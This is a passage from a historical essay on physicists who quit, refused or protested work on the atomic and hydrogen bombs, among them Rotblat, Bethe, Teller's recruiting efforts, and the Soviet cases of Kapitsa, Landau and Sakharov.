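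His campaigning started earlier. He helped found Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association and organized its Atom Train, a traveling exhibition on the good and bad sides of nuclear energy. He was especially worried about the hydrogen bomb, which he had known about since Los Alamos. Through this work he came to know Bertrand Russell and signed the 1955 manifesto, as did Max Born. Two years later he helped organize a meeting of scientists in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, the first of the Pugwash Conferences on the dangers of weapons of mass destruction. In 1995 he and the organization shared the Nobel Peace Prize for trying to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international affairs and eventually eliminate them.

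None of this made him confident that he would refuse the next time. He was not an absolute pacifist, he wrote, and "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way".

### Was he the only one?

Two better-connected physicists left Los Alamos before Rotblat did, and neither said that he objected to the bomb.

Edward Condon went to Los Alamos in the spring of 1943 as Oppenheimer's second-in-command. In a 1968 interview with the historian Charles Weiner, *Edward Condon*, he recalled chaos, with hardly any water, too little electricity, poor machine shops, and a rule against scientists contacting their own suppliers. Groves wanted the scientists to accept Army commissions and, as Condon understood him, insisted that everyone inside the fence stay until six months after the war. There was also no high school for Condon's daughter, and Westinghouse wanted him back to work on radar. In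 the interview, he could not say which of these reasons had been decisive. *Here's your damned organization chart*, an article on the laboratory's early administration, gives compartmentalization as his reason for resigning and April 26 as the date.

Condon left Los Alamos but soon returned to the Manhattan Project. By September 1943 he was at Berkeley, heading the theoretical group in Ernest Lawrence's laboratory, which was developing a method of separating uranium for the plant at Oak Ridge. He stayed until February 1945. Secrecy was strict there too, but his family could live in an ordinary town, so his objection was clearly to the conditions at Los Alamos. In March 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities began a campaign against him, which *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang, 2001) describes as the most public political attack on a scientist in the Cold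 War up to that time. The campaign was not punishment for leaving, since he had gone straight back to the same project.

Felix Bloch, a Swiss-born physicist from Stanford, is a closer match for Rotblat. He went to Los Alamos in the summer of 1943, unsure that he could live in a military setting but feeling a duty to try. In *Interview of Felix Bloch* (Weiner, 1968), he said that the theoretical work did not suit him, so he turned to experiments that his colleagues needed before they would believe in a new design. After that, he thought he was of little further use. He hated the surveillance and the opening of letters, though he wondered whether he was rationalizing. He also said that he had joined only because the Germans might build the bomb first, and that he had come to think this unlikely, though without any real evidence.

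Bloch left in November 1943, to the annoyance of Oppenheimer and other friends, for a Harvard laboratory that worked on countermeasures to German radar. The radio techniques he learned there helped him develop the work on nuclear magnetic resonance for which he shared the 1952 Nobel Prize in Physics. He had joined for the same reason as Rotblat and had begun to doubt it a year sooner. Rotblat thought the end of the German threat made it wrong to continue, but for Bloch it seems only to have removed a reason to put up with a place he disliked.

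With Rotblat, that makes three known departures from a laboratory of hundreds of scientists. Three is a minimum, because no one would have interviewed an obscure physicist who left for another job. But there is no sign that the laboratory ever had more than a trickle of resignations.

Sources make stronger and weaker versions of the claim that Rotblat was unique. The 2013 article on his archive describes him as the only scientist to walk out of the Manhattan Project, which Bloch's departure disproves. The Department of Energy says only that no other wartime scientist left Los Alamos for moral reasons. The physicist John Holdren (2005), in *Retrospective*, extends this to the whole American-British project, but limits it to those who left on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Holdren was not an independent source, since according to Rotblat's interview with Sherwin, he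 got Rotblat to write the 1985 article by making it a condition of a favor.

The more careful versions are consistent with what Condon and Bloch said about themselves, but almost impossible to prove. If anyone else left under a cover story like Rotblat's, the files would list only family reasons for the departure.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat was puzzled that so few others quit, since many of his colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. These colleagues wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others were willing to wait longer, because the bomb might save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people a minority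 with a social conscience, and thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how it was used.

He had limited evidence for this. Once he had asked to leave, he could not discuss the subject with anyone, and he told Sherwin that he had mentioned Groves's remark to one colleague at most. His explanation therefore rests on conversations he had before he decided to leave and others long afterward, when everyone knew what the bomb had done. Some of the later conversations were with Manhattan Project veterans he met through Pugwash, which drew people who were worried about nuclear weapons. He is a reasonable source for what troubled colleagues told him, but much less reliable on the views of the untroubled majority.

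Rotblat's list also leaves out a simpler reason. Most of his colleagues did not know, as he did, that there would be no German bomb. Norris writes that Groves himself was convinced of this only around the start of December 1944, and then tried to limit the spread of the news so that the scientists would keep working. Sherwin recalled that the physicist Philip Morrison was still trying, quite late in the war, to work out from German supply movements what the enemy was doing. So when Rotblat sailed, few people at Los Alamos had the same grounds for leaving. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, everyone knew there would be no German bomb, so the scientists' decision to carry on for the last three months before Hiroshima needs another explanation.

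Other participants partly support Rotblat's account. Robert Wilson, who ran the cyclotron group in which Rotblat worked, had qualms but stayed to the end, so he seems to belong to Rotblat's conscientious minority. Bloch confirmed that fear of Germany brought in many of his colleagues. Condon described a motive that Rotblat's list does not quite cover. He said that when American physicists began to move into war research in 1940, the young men in his laboratory were eager to join and would have felt left out otherwise. People who join because everyone else is joining have a reason to stay as long as everyone else does, even if the original purpose no longer applies.

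Memories this old need some caution, as a mistake of Condon's shows. For about twenty years he believed he had written the first Los Alamos report, an introduction to the problem for new arrivals. When he obtained a declassified copy in 1964, he learned from its opening lines that the ideas came from lectures by the physicist Robert Serber and that he had only written them up. Rotblat published his own recollections after about forty years.

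### Protest without departure

Some scientists who stayed tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. In June 1945 seven members of the Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent a report to the Interim Committee, which advised the US government on atomic policy. The signers included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had been a persuasive recruiter. La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* reprints the report's conclusions.

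The Franck Report was mainly an argument about American interests. It argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, because other countries' scientists already understood the basic physics. Without international control an arms race would follow, and the United States would do badly in it because its people and industry were packed into a few large cities. A surprise attack on Japan would lose America the world's support and make an agreement on control harder to reach. The signers therefore preferred that the United States first reveal the bomb in a demonstration over uninhabited land.

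The Franck Report did not propose stopping work on the bomb. It said that if international control looked hopeless, it might be better to postpone even a demonstration, because with enough money for further development the United States could use the time to lengthen its lead. That position was far from that of Joseph Rotblat, who quit the project, and further still from that of Lise Meitner, who refused to join it.

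The Interim Committee considered a demonstration and rejected it. Its members liked the idea of saving lives but did not think anyone could arrange a demonstration convincing enough to end the war. Szilard had already tried and failed to persuade James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that July, with a memorandum of his own. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* reports that his petition to Truman also went unheeded.

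Groves seems to have tolerated dissenters for as long as he needed them. In November 1946, shortly before handing the project over to the Atomic Energy Commission, he wrote to its chairman, David Lilienthal, that he had cleared certain people despite "considerable doubt" about their character, associations and loyalty because their knowledge was vital. He now saw no reason why the commission could not get rid of them. He gave no names. Wellerstein guesses that he meant people such as Szilard and Morrison, and perhaps even Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, who in Wellerstein's view "signed too many petitions" for the security officers' liking. Lilienthal replied that Groves could hardly have thought these people very dangerous, since he had kept them on well after Hiroshima. Groves answered that removing someone took time.

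After the bombings, many of the scientists formed groups that eventually merged into the Federation of American Scientists, which pressed for international control of nuclear energy. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had signed the Franck Report, edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from its founding in December 1945 until he died in 1973. The *Bulletin* published Rotblat's account in 1985.

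## Refusing the hydrogen bomb

From October 1949, supporters of the hydrogen bomb asked many of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb to help make a weapon perhaps a thousand times more powerful. These physicists were in a better position to refuse than anyone the Manhattan Project had approached. They knew what the new work was for and what an atomic bomb did to a city, and most had university posts they could stay in. The country was also at peace until the Korean War began in June 1950. If experienced scientists can delay a weapon by refusing to work on it, we would expect to see it here.

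Few of them had objected earlier. The Hungarian-born physicist Edward Teller had promoted the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, since 1942. *In Any Light*, by the historians Galison and Bernstein (1989), reports that none of the scientists at wartime Los Alamos expressed moral doubts about it. After Hiroshima, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the government against developing the bomb, and Compton wrote that they would prefer defeat in war to a victory won by using it. But by early 1947 Fermi again favored developing it, and Compton changed his mind soon afterward as relations with the Soviet Union got worse. Even then, the work made little progress. By Teller's count, three senior physicists spent a combined eleven months on it between 1947 and 1949, with two or three assistants to do calculations.

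The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, made the question of whether to build a hydrogen bomb urgent. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez went to Washington to lobby for one. The commission asked its scientific advisers what to do.

### The advisers' report of October 1949

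Oppenheimer chaired the commission's nine-member General Advisory Committee, eight of whom met in Washington from October 28 to 30. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back. The others disagreed at first. James Conant, the president of Harvard, opposed the Super on moral grounds, while Fermi thought the country had to explore it. Isidor Rabi expected the government to go ahead anyway, so he thought the only question was who would be willing to join.

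By the Sunday all eight opposed an all-out effort. Their practical objections were that nobody could properly test the design without exploding a complete bomb, and that it might be no cheaper, for the area it destroyed, than the atomic bombs the country already had. But they put the chance of success within five years at better than even, so their case did not depend on the weapon being impossible. Their main objection was that nobody could confine such a large bomb to military targets, and that it would take the policy of killing civilians much further than the atomic bomb had. The same report recommended a larger and more varied stock of atomic bombs, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general.

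Six of the eight, including Conant and Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the country could answer a Soviet attack with atomic bombs. They thought that building the Super would turn world opinion against the United States and that giving it up would set an example of restraint.

Fermi and Rabi used harsher language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they asked for less, because they made renunciation depend on what the Soviet Union did. They wanted Washington to invite other nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. The pledge could work without inspectors, they argued, because a country would have to test such a bomb and others could detect the test from a distance. They implied that if the Soviets built one anyway, the United States would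 need one too.

Galison and Bernstein find gaps in both positions. The majority did not adequately explain why America would be safe without the weapon if the Soviets had it. The minority did not explain why America would need it in that case, since they too thought atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Neither group explained why they had supported slow research on the Super since 1947 and now wanted to stop it.

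Lee DuBridge, a member of the majority and president of Caltech, tried to strengthen the case that December. He calculated that a bomb with a thousand times the energy would destroy only about a hundred times the area, and that about thirty atomic bombs would do as well against any realistic target. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, had used similar arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. He could see no moral line between one large bomb and many smaller ones that could do the same damage. This was a difficulty for the advisers, because the more easily atomic bombs could replace the Super, the harder it was to treat the Super as uniquely evil. DuBridge replied that he did not need to claim that atomic bombs were moral, because a great step forward in weapons of terror would worsen the country's moral position, whatever it already was.

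Oppenheimer told Alvarez during the meeting that if the United States did not build the bomb, the Soviets would not either. This now looks too hopeful. The physicist Herbert York says in the introduction to Hans Bethe's *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1989) that the Soviets had begun their own program by 1949 if not earlier, so American restraint would have had to stop work already under way. Fermi and Rabi's pledge might have worked better, since it at least gave the Soviets something to agree to, but nobody tried it.

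### Truman's decision

The commissioners voted three to two against the Super on November 9. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States to lack it. Truman then asked three officials for advice: David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who opposed the bomb; Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who wanted it; and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. After talking to Oppenheimer, Acheson said he could not understand how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On January 31, 1950, all three recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. Galison and Bernstein call the decision virtually inevitable. In a poll taken that week, 73 percent of Americans supported it.

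When Lilienthal brought the news to the advisory committee that afternoon, he found the mood funereal. Some members asked whether they should resign, and he urged them not to. Fermi left when his term ended later that year, and Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge stayed until theirs ended in 1952. They kept their access to the program, but Truman had ordered secrecy, so they could not easily explain their objections to colleagues the laboratory was trying to hire.

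The next day Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, who had attended a Los Alamos conference on the Super in 1946, had spied for the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs had learned anything useful there, because there was so little to learn. In March, partly because he feared that Fuchs had, Truman secretly ordered preparations to produce the bomb, before anyone knew whether it could work.

### Teller's recruiting tour

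In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, Teller urged physicists to go back to the weapons laboratories. He wrote that they had been "on a honeymoon with mesons", the subatomic particles then in fashion. He argued that a scientist's job was to find out how nature worked, and that the American people and their representatives should decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb.

He also toured several universities in late winter and spring, with poor results. He told congressional staff that he was "shocked at the icyness" of his younger colleagues, according to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a dissertation chapter on the obstacles to the hydrogen bomb. Many of them did not want to deal with secrecy, loyalty checks, clearances, the FBI and politicians. Some had moral objections to the bomb. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, thought good people would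 stay away as long as security rules kept them from learning how far the project had got. During the war, Seaborg could recruit chemists before telling them what the work was. By 1950 physicists had lived under those rules, and fewer of them would agree to that again.

Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor as director of Los Alamos, kept Washington informed about individual candidates. In March 1950 he described Richard Feynman as "pretty definitely 'no'". He reported that Julian Schwinger, a theorist at Harvard, would not come as things stood but might if Conant signaled his approval, and he called Herman Feshbach's joining "dubious". Bradbury's messages do not include the men's reasons, so Feynman and Schwinger count as refusers, and Feshbach as a probable one, but not necessarily as moral objectors.

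Teller blamed the advisory committee. He complained to William Borden, McMahon's chief aide, that a man like Conant or Oppenheimer could do a great deal informally to help or hurt recruiting. Bradbury described Oppenheimer as "neutral" so far and wanted more than that from him. In 1952 the chemist Kenneth Pitzer went further and told the FBI that Oppenheimer had persuaded outstanding scientists not to work on the bomb. The known opposition of such eminent men probably made refusal more respectable, as Schwinger's reported willingness to take a hint from Conant suggests. But this is different from a campaign to keep people away, and Hans Bethe's case, the one Teller knew best, does not fit Pitzer's charge well.

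Fermi's refusal was partial at most, similar to Rabi's arrangement with Los Alamos during the war. He opposed the Super as an adviser and called it evil, but he gave the program some of his time and a good deal of his judgment. In the summer of 1950 he was at Los Alamos, studying with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam whether the design would work. In the fall of 1951 Teller wanted Fermi, Bethe or Oppenheimer to take charge of the hydrogen bomb work. Fermi did not take the job, but Galison and Bernstein say only that he and Bethe were not available.

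### Hans Bethe

Bethe was the recruit Teller wanted most. He had worked on the idea of a hydrogen bomb with Teller and Oppenheimer in the summer of 1942, and then headed the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos. After the war he went back to Cornell University. He wrote that he and his colleagues felt they had done their duty, like the soldiers, and deserved to return to science and teaching.

Teller came to Ithaca in October 1949 to ask Bethe to return to Los Alamos full-time. Teller told Alvarez that they could count on Bethe, and on October 21 Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that Bethe was seriously considering it. Around this time Bethe and Teller went to see Oppenheimer in Princeton. Oppenheimer showed them a letter in which Conant opposed the hydrogen bomb, and Teller left convinced that Bethe would now refuse.

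Teller was right that Bethe would refuse to work on the hydrogen bomb, but Oppenheimer was probably not the reason. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe’s Interview (1982)*, Bethe told the historian Martin Sherwin that he could not tell from the meeting whether Oppenheimer opposed the bomb, and that he had made up his own mind. He then talked to two friends, Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek. Bethe and Weisskopf agreed that even if the United States won a war with hydrogen bombs, the world would no longer be the one they wanted to preserve.

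In 1982 Bethe recalled making his decision before these conversations, but a letter from the time suggests that they mattered more than he remembered. He wrote to Weisskopf on October 31 that their discussion had been "most wholesome" and that he felt much better for it. His friends may have settled a decision he was still uneasy about. Neither account supports the idea that Oppenheimer talked him out of joining.

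By then Bethe had also appeared before the advisory committee. When its members asked him whether the bomb was feasible, he said this was uncertain. He then volunteered his opinion that the country should not build it.

In February 1950, after Truman's decision, he wrote to Bradbury that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", and that he would take no part in any discussion of it, though he might reconsider if war broke out. He also campaigned in public, which no refuser could have done during the war. He and eleven other prominent physicists asked the United States to pledge never to use the hydrogen bomb first. He joined Einstein, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal on Eleanor Roosevelt's television program, and wrote for *Scientific American*. When he visited Los Alamos around April 1 and defended the advisory committee, he met "almost universal hostility"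 from the people already there, who did not share the doubts of those who stayed away.

After war broke out in Korea, Bethe agreed that summer to work on the bomb as a consultant. Galison and Bernstein attribute his return to the war and to fear of the Soviet Union. Bethe told the 1954 hearing, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, that he started work mainly because he hoped to prove that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, which would have protected both sides. The two explanations are compatible, since he had warned Bradbury that a war might change his mind. But his own explanation was a more comfortable motive to remember than fear, and he gave it four years later, at a hearing into the loyalty of a friend who had also opposed the bomb.

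In the spring of 1951 Teller and Ulam found a design that looked almost certain to work. Bethe now thought the United States should have the bomb first and as soon as possible. According to his interview with Sherwin, he presented the new idea to the advisory committee in Princeton that June, because Teller thought Oppenheimer and Rabi would take it better from him. Early in 1952 he was back at Los Alamos while the theorists there solved serious problems in the design of the first test device.

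Bethe's outright refusal had therefore lasted less than a year, and the program took him back as soon as he was willing. His objection was strong but conditional, as Fermi and Rabi's was. At the hearing, a lawyer asked whether he would have felt differently in 1949 if the working design had already existed, and he said he might have. Max Born, by contrast, had opposed killing civilians from the air however the war was going. Bethe thought the hydrogen bomb was wrong but that it would be worse for the Soviets to have the only one, so he could refuse to work on it only while it seemed possible that nobody would have one.

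### How short of people was Los Alamos?

Teller's complaint about missing scientists had some basis. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms* counts thirty-five senior theorists at Los Alamos in 1945 and eight in 1946. There were twelve experienced weapons theorists in 1947, fourteen in 1948, and twenty-two full-time theorists by the end of 1949. These theorists also had to improve the atomic bomb, which took priority. Well-known consultants such as Bethe, Fermi and the mathematician John von Neumann typically came for a few months a year.

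However, the largest drop came in 1945 and 1946, when hardly anyone was being asked to build the hydrogen bomb, so nobody was refusing to. According to Bethe, the scientists wanted to go back to open research, and the younger ones wanted to finish their training. Living conditions then made it hard to replace them. The Army had built Los Alamos as a temporary camp, and in 1947 most of its 7,000 inhabitants still lived in wartime buildings. When the head of the Theoretical Division asked for more staff in February 1948, Bradbury was reluctant to hire them because he had nowhere to house them.

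In 1950, while the best-known candidates were turning Teller down, the division grew from twenty-two scientists to thirty-five, by Bradbury's figures. Los Alamos also lengthened its working week from forty hours to forty-eight and planned to hire some 400 people within a year. Most of the new scientists had just finished their doctorates. Bethe pointed out that the laboratory could find them only because universities had trained so many physicists since the war. Some of these recruits had probably been taught by scientists who had left Los Alamos.

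The new staff did not satisfy Teller, who thought a dozen good scientists could be worth as much as the rest of the 400. Bradbury said he could use "a Bethe or two, but they don't come by the dozen". That summer Teller and John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had joined him, reported that the number of theorists at Los Alamos had fallen. This conflicts with Bradbury's figures unless most of the recruits arrived later in the year, which is possible, since the laboratory was expecting many of them that summer. Teller and Wheeler also reported that only about a dozen theorists had been working on the hydrogen bomb, and that a shortage of "the right men" made analysis the main bottleneck. So the refusals seem to have deprived Los Alamos of experience and talent more than they reduced the size of its staff.

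### Matterhorn and Livermore

Wheeler had not wanted to join either. He was on sabbatical in Europe when the commission asked him, and he put off deciding until he stayed with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. At breakfast Bohr asked whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb. Wheeler left for Los Alamos. Six years earlier, Bohr's talk of a coming arms race had influenced Rotblat the other way, helping to make him uneasy about Los Alamos.

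By the end of 1950 Wheeler had concluded that theorists would not move to New Mexico. He told Lawrence that he had "decided to take the work to the men". He set up a group called Project Matterhorn B (B for bomb) under a contract between the commission and Princeton University. It moved into a university research center in May 1951, and its members included von Neumann and the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer. Wheeler told his department chairman that if graduate students were going to train on war projects anyway, they could hardly find a better one. Bradbury opposed the plan because he feared it would weaken Los Alamos further.

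Matterhorn removed some of the objections that had driven Edward Condon out of Los Alamos in 1943, because a physicist could work on the bomb and live in an ordinary university town. In March 1951 Wheeler wrote to Feynman, his former student, putting the chance of war by September at 40 percent or more and saying that Feynman would make more difference at Princeton than anywhere else in the country. Feynman, who was planning to spend the next year in Brazil, declined, so the isolation of New Mexico can't have been the only obstacle to recruiting physicists. He may have disliked the weapon, the secrecy or the idea of giving up Brazil.

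Teller had apparently proposed a second laboratory as early as October 1949, and he argued for it before the advisory committee in December 1951. He said recruiting had been disappointing, partly because the country was not in a "hot war" and partly because of "unexpected rebuffs" from Los Alamos. He thought he could attract competent scientists to a new, more flexible laboratory. The committee had said that year that Los Alamos was adequate for the job, but Teller had support in Congress and elsewhere in Washington. The commission officially established the laboratory at Livermore, California, in July 1952.

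Livermore came too late to affect the first hydrogen bombs. Bethe wrote in 1954 that Los Alamos had planned all the essentials of that spring's tests before Livermore existed. He also quoted Bradbury as saying that Los Alamos had developed every successful hydrogen weapon so far. In 1982 Bethe added that Livermore had since contributed greatly. If the refusals of 1950 helped Teller make his case for a second laboratory, they helped leave the country with two permanent weapons laboratories instead of one. But Teller also quarreled with the leaders of Los Alamos over schedules and staff, and he would probably have asked for his own laboratory anyway.

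### Did missing scientists delay the bomb?

Teller made the strongest claim that the project was delayed at the 1954 hearing, after which Oppenheimer lost his security clearance. Teller testified that if Oppenheimer had given the project his moral support in 1945, many scientists would have stayed at Los Alamos and the United States would have had the hydrogen bomb about four years earlier. Strauss had likewise complained in 1952 that the project lagged because some physicists disliked it and its staff was small.

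Bethe told the same hearing that there had been no delay. When Truman gave the order in January 1950, there was no clear technical program to carry out, and adding people could not have sped up the work over the next year. The program then depended on a sudden inspiration of Teller's, which nobody could have planned.

Both men had a personal stake in the dispute. Teller had persuaded the government to pursue a design that failed, and a shortage of staff was a more flattering explanation than a mistake. Bethe had refused to join in 1949, so it suited him to conclude that his absence had made no difference. Their accounts can be checked against what the theorists found and when they found it.

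In 1949 both sides in the debate had the same design in mind, but the computers of the time were too slow for anyone to calculate properly whether it would work. Early in 1950 Ulam decided on his own initiative to check part of it by hand. He and an assistant found that the 1946 calculations by Teller's group were wrong, and that summer he and Fermi found further problems. When Teller met the advisory committee that fall, he could offer "little more than determination", according to the commission's official history. Teller and Ulam reported the first half of the new idea on March 9, 1951, and Teller worked out the rest within a month. Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale device on November 1, 1952.

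This sequence supports Bethe on the main point. Until March 1951 the program lacked a workable design, and more engineers and technicians would only have sped up work on the wrong bomb. Bethe also argued that if the idea had come earlier, it would have taken longer to turn into a weapon, because Los Alamos did not have good enough atomic bombs or fast enough computers until about 1951. Even Teller had proposed in 1947 delaying the work for two years until computers improved.

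But Bethe went too far in saying that more people could not have helped. They might have found the flaw sooner, since two people exposed it with only some hand calculation. In his 1954 essay, Bethe allowed that with more theorists after the war, Los Alamos might have known by the fall of 1949 that the old design would probably fail. He also admitted that someone could in principle have thought of the new design earlier. More theorists would not have guaranteed that, but a group that included Bethe, Feynman and Schwinger might have had a better chance.

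The dates also limit how much delay the refusals could have caused. Teller counted his four years from 1945, when people were leaving to teach and study. The refusals began in October 1949, and the new design came seventeen months later. Even if the refusers had, implausibly, found the design on their first day, it would have come at most seventeen months sooner. The bomb itself would have been brought forward by less than that if the computers were not ready. A delay of some months is possible, but there is no positive evidence of one.

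Once the design existed, the program could do without almost anyone. In September 1951 Los Alamos urged Teller, the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate, to direct the theoretical work on the first test device. He wanted an earlier test date, doubted that his colleagues were up to the job, and left, so he counts as a leaver by the definitions used here. The laboratory finished the theoretical design in June 1952 and tested the device on schedule.

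Some of the bomb's opponents may have hastened its development. Bethe believed that Teller's despair at the failure of the old design drove him to the new one. If so, Ulam and Fermi sped up the weapon with their calculations showing that the old design failed. Fermi had called the bomb evil less than a year before he began those calculations.

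## What a state can do to a scientist who says no

Hans Bethe refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, campaigned against it in public, and returned to Los Alamos as a consultant within months. A Soviet physicist could not have done this, because the government was the only employer, decided who could leave the country, and had made it a crime in June 1940 to quit a job without permission. Even so, the most famous Soviet physicists who fell out with the weapons program were not killed, though they lost their posts, their freedom to travel and their privacy. Saddam Hussein's Iraq treated its best-known refuser far more brutally.

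### Pyotr Kapitsa

In 1934, long before anyone asked him to work on a bomb, Kapitsa went home to the Soviet Union for the summer and the authorities would not let him leave. He specialized in magnetism and low temperatures, had worked under Ernest Rutherford in Cambridge for thirteen years, and had often made such visits before. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991) describes police agents following him openly and colleagues approving of his detention even in private. When he proposed giving up physics for physiology, officials objected. They were building him an institute in Moscow and bought his Cambridge equipment for it. In April 1936 he compared the government to someone who takes a neighbor's violin and then uses it "to hammer nails into a stone wall". He could not do research again until that fall.

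In August 1945 Stalin put Pyotr Kapitsa on the Special Committee that ran the atomic project under Lavrentiy Beria. Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov were the only scientists among its nine members. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin on October 3 and again on November 25, asking to be released from the work. He complained that Beria held the conductor's baton but could not read the score.

The historian David Holloway, reviewing Kapitsa's letters in The New York Review of Books in 1990, concluded that Kapitsa objected to Beria's heavy-handed management and to copying the Americans when there might be a cheaper and quicker way, but not to a Soviet bomb. For decades, many people in the West believed he had refused on moral grounds, which the letters, published in Moscow in 1989, do not support. The news agency JTA, in *Dr. Kapitsa, Famed Jewish Scientist, Reported Now Free in Russia*, repeated a New York Times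 report that he had been under house arrest from 1946 until after Stalin's death for refusing to work on nuclear weapons. The story of a refusal came from Beria, who told people that Kapitsa was a poor patriot and was trying to avoid the work.

Kozhevnikov doubts that Kapitsa wanted to resign. In the November letter, Kapitsa argued for a single plan under a single leader chosen for past accomplishments, and complained that he felt responsible for the whole project but had no power over it. This reads like a bid for Kurchatov's job. If so, Kapitsa was bluffing about resigning, but Stalin released him that December. Kapitsa still counts as someone who quit, but his reasons were closer to Edward Condon's than to Joseph Rotblat's.

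At first Kapitsa faced no other consequences. He kept his institute and his post as head of the government's oxygen industry, which used a process he had invented. Then in April 1946 Stalin wrote to him, for the only time, and mentioned that they might meet. According to Holloway, this alarmed Beria, who asked for permission to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin answered, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him."

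The government removed Kapitsa through a technical inquiry. A commission examined his latest oxygen machine and found only slight defects, so the government told it to review all his work on oxygen and added three engineers whom he considered his opponents. The second report was much harsher. On August 17, 1946, a decree dismissed him from the institute, and he also lost the oxygen post. No document proves that Beria arranged this, though Kozhevnikov thinks it likely. Kapitsa had also made an enemy of the official whose agency he had absorbed the year before, and that man now took over his oxygen job.

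The "house arrest" was looser than newspapers reported. Kapitsa moved to his dacha because his Moscow home stood on the institute's grounds. He held teaching posts at Moscow University until January 1950, when he lost the last one, apparently for missing the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. At the dacha he set up a small laboratory and studied energy beams as a defense against aircraft and missiles. He drew the leadership's attention to the military value of this research, which is hard to reconcile with the story that he gave up his career rather than make weapons.

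Kapitsa wrote to the new leadership soon after Beria's arrest in the summer of 1953. The Academy of Sciences gave his dacha laboratory official status that August, and he got his institute back in January 1955, by which time others had built the bomb. He did not visit Western Europe again until 1965.

### Lev Landau

The theorist Lev Landau worked at Kapitsa's institute. When the secret police arrested Landau in April 1938, Kapitsa wrote to Stalin the same day. A year later Kapitsa gave Beria a written guarantee of Landau's behavior, and the police let Landau go. Landau had therefore already spent a year in a Soviet prison when he began doing calculations for the bomb.

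The best evidence of Landau's attitude is a report on him that the KGB sent to the Communist Party's Central Committee in December 1957. Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) provides an unverified English translation. The KGB drew on informers and hidden microphones, so the report quotes private remarks from the time, unlike the memoirs that much of this history relies on. But its officers were making a case that Landau was anti-Soviet, and they chose the quotations.

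According to the report, Landau was determined in 1952 to do as little weapons work as possible. He said that a reasonable person should stay as far from it as he could, but that "every refusal and self-removal from such projects should be done very carefully". The following January he told a friend that he would do only pure science if it were not for "Clause 5", the entry for ethnicity in Soviet identity papers. Landau was Jewish, and that month the Soviet press accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. He said classified projects gave him "some influence", and he seems to have regarded the work as protection.

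His foot-dragging may not have hurt the program much, because a very good theorist can be very useful even when he does the minimum. *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2008), a study of the files of the agency that ran the project, credits him with important work on reactor theory and on the calculations behind the first atomic and hydrogen bombs.

The KGB report describes Landau refusing classified work in late March 1955, two years after Stalin's death. Avraami Zavenyagin, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, had summoned him and another physicist, Vitaly Ginzburg. On the way, Landau warned Ginzburg not to ask for him. The minister was friendly, and Landau quickly persuaded those present that he should not do classified work. He agreed only to talk about it from time to time, and told an informer afterward that "there will be no talks". Popular accounts say that Landau quit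 as soon as Stalin died, in March 1953, but the KGB report does not connect the two events. Stalin's death probably made the 1955 conversation much safer, but the idea that it led Landau to refuse is a guess.

The KGB thought that Landau also wanted to leave secret work so that he could travel abroad. But in 1957 he and his collaborator Evgeny Lifshitz were still discussing why they weren't allowed to go. Lifshitz thought the authorities were afraid that Landau would defect. Someone close to Landau had told the KGB that nobody could guarantee his return. Landau had also told a visiting American, Victor Weisskopf, which of his colleagues had worked on the bombs, and this probably made the authorities less willing to let him travel. He still knew secrets after he stopped doing secret work, and the state continued to treat him as a security risk. He kept his post, however, and won a Nobel Prize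 in 1962.

### Andrei Sakharov

The Soviet authorities removed Sakharov, the leading designer of their hydrogen bomb, from weapons work because of what he wrote. He did not resign, so he counts as an excluded scientist. He had been outspoken from the start. According to the online biography at sakharov.space, he turned down an invitation to join the Communist Party in 1948 and told a KGB general that he condemned the mass arrests of innocent people. The biography suggests that this might have ruined someone less important to the bomb.

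Sakharov was still working on new weapons in the 1960s, according to the American Institute of Physics history *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*. In 1967 he sent the leadership a secret memorandum advising them to accept an American proposal for a moratorium on missile defenses, and asked to publish an article on the subject. Officials refused. The same year he wrote to the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in defense of imprisoned dissidents. He was demoted and lost nearly half his pay because of that letter, according to Time's *Sakharov*, an introduction to extracts from his memoirs.

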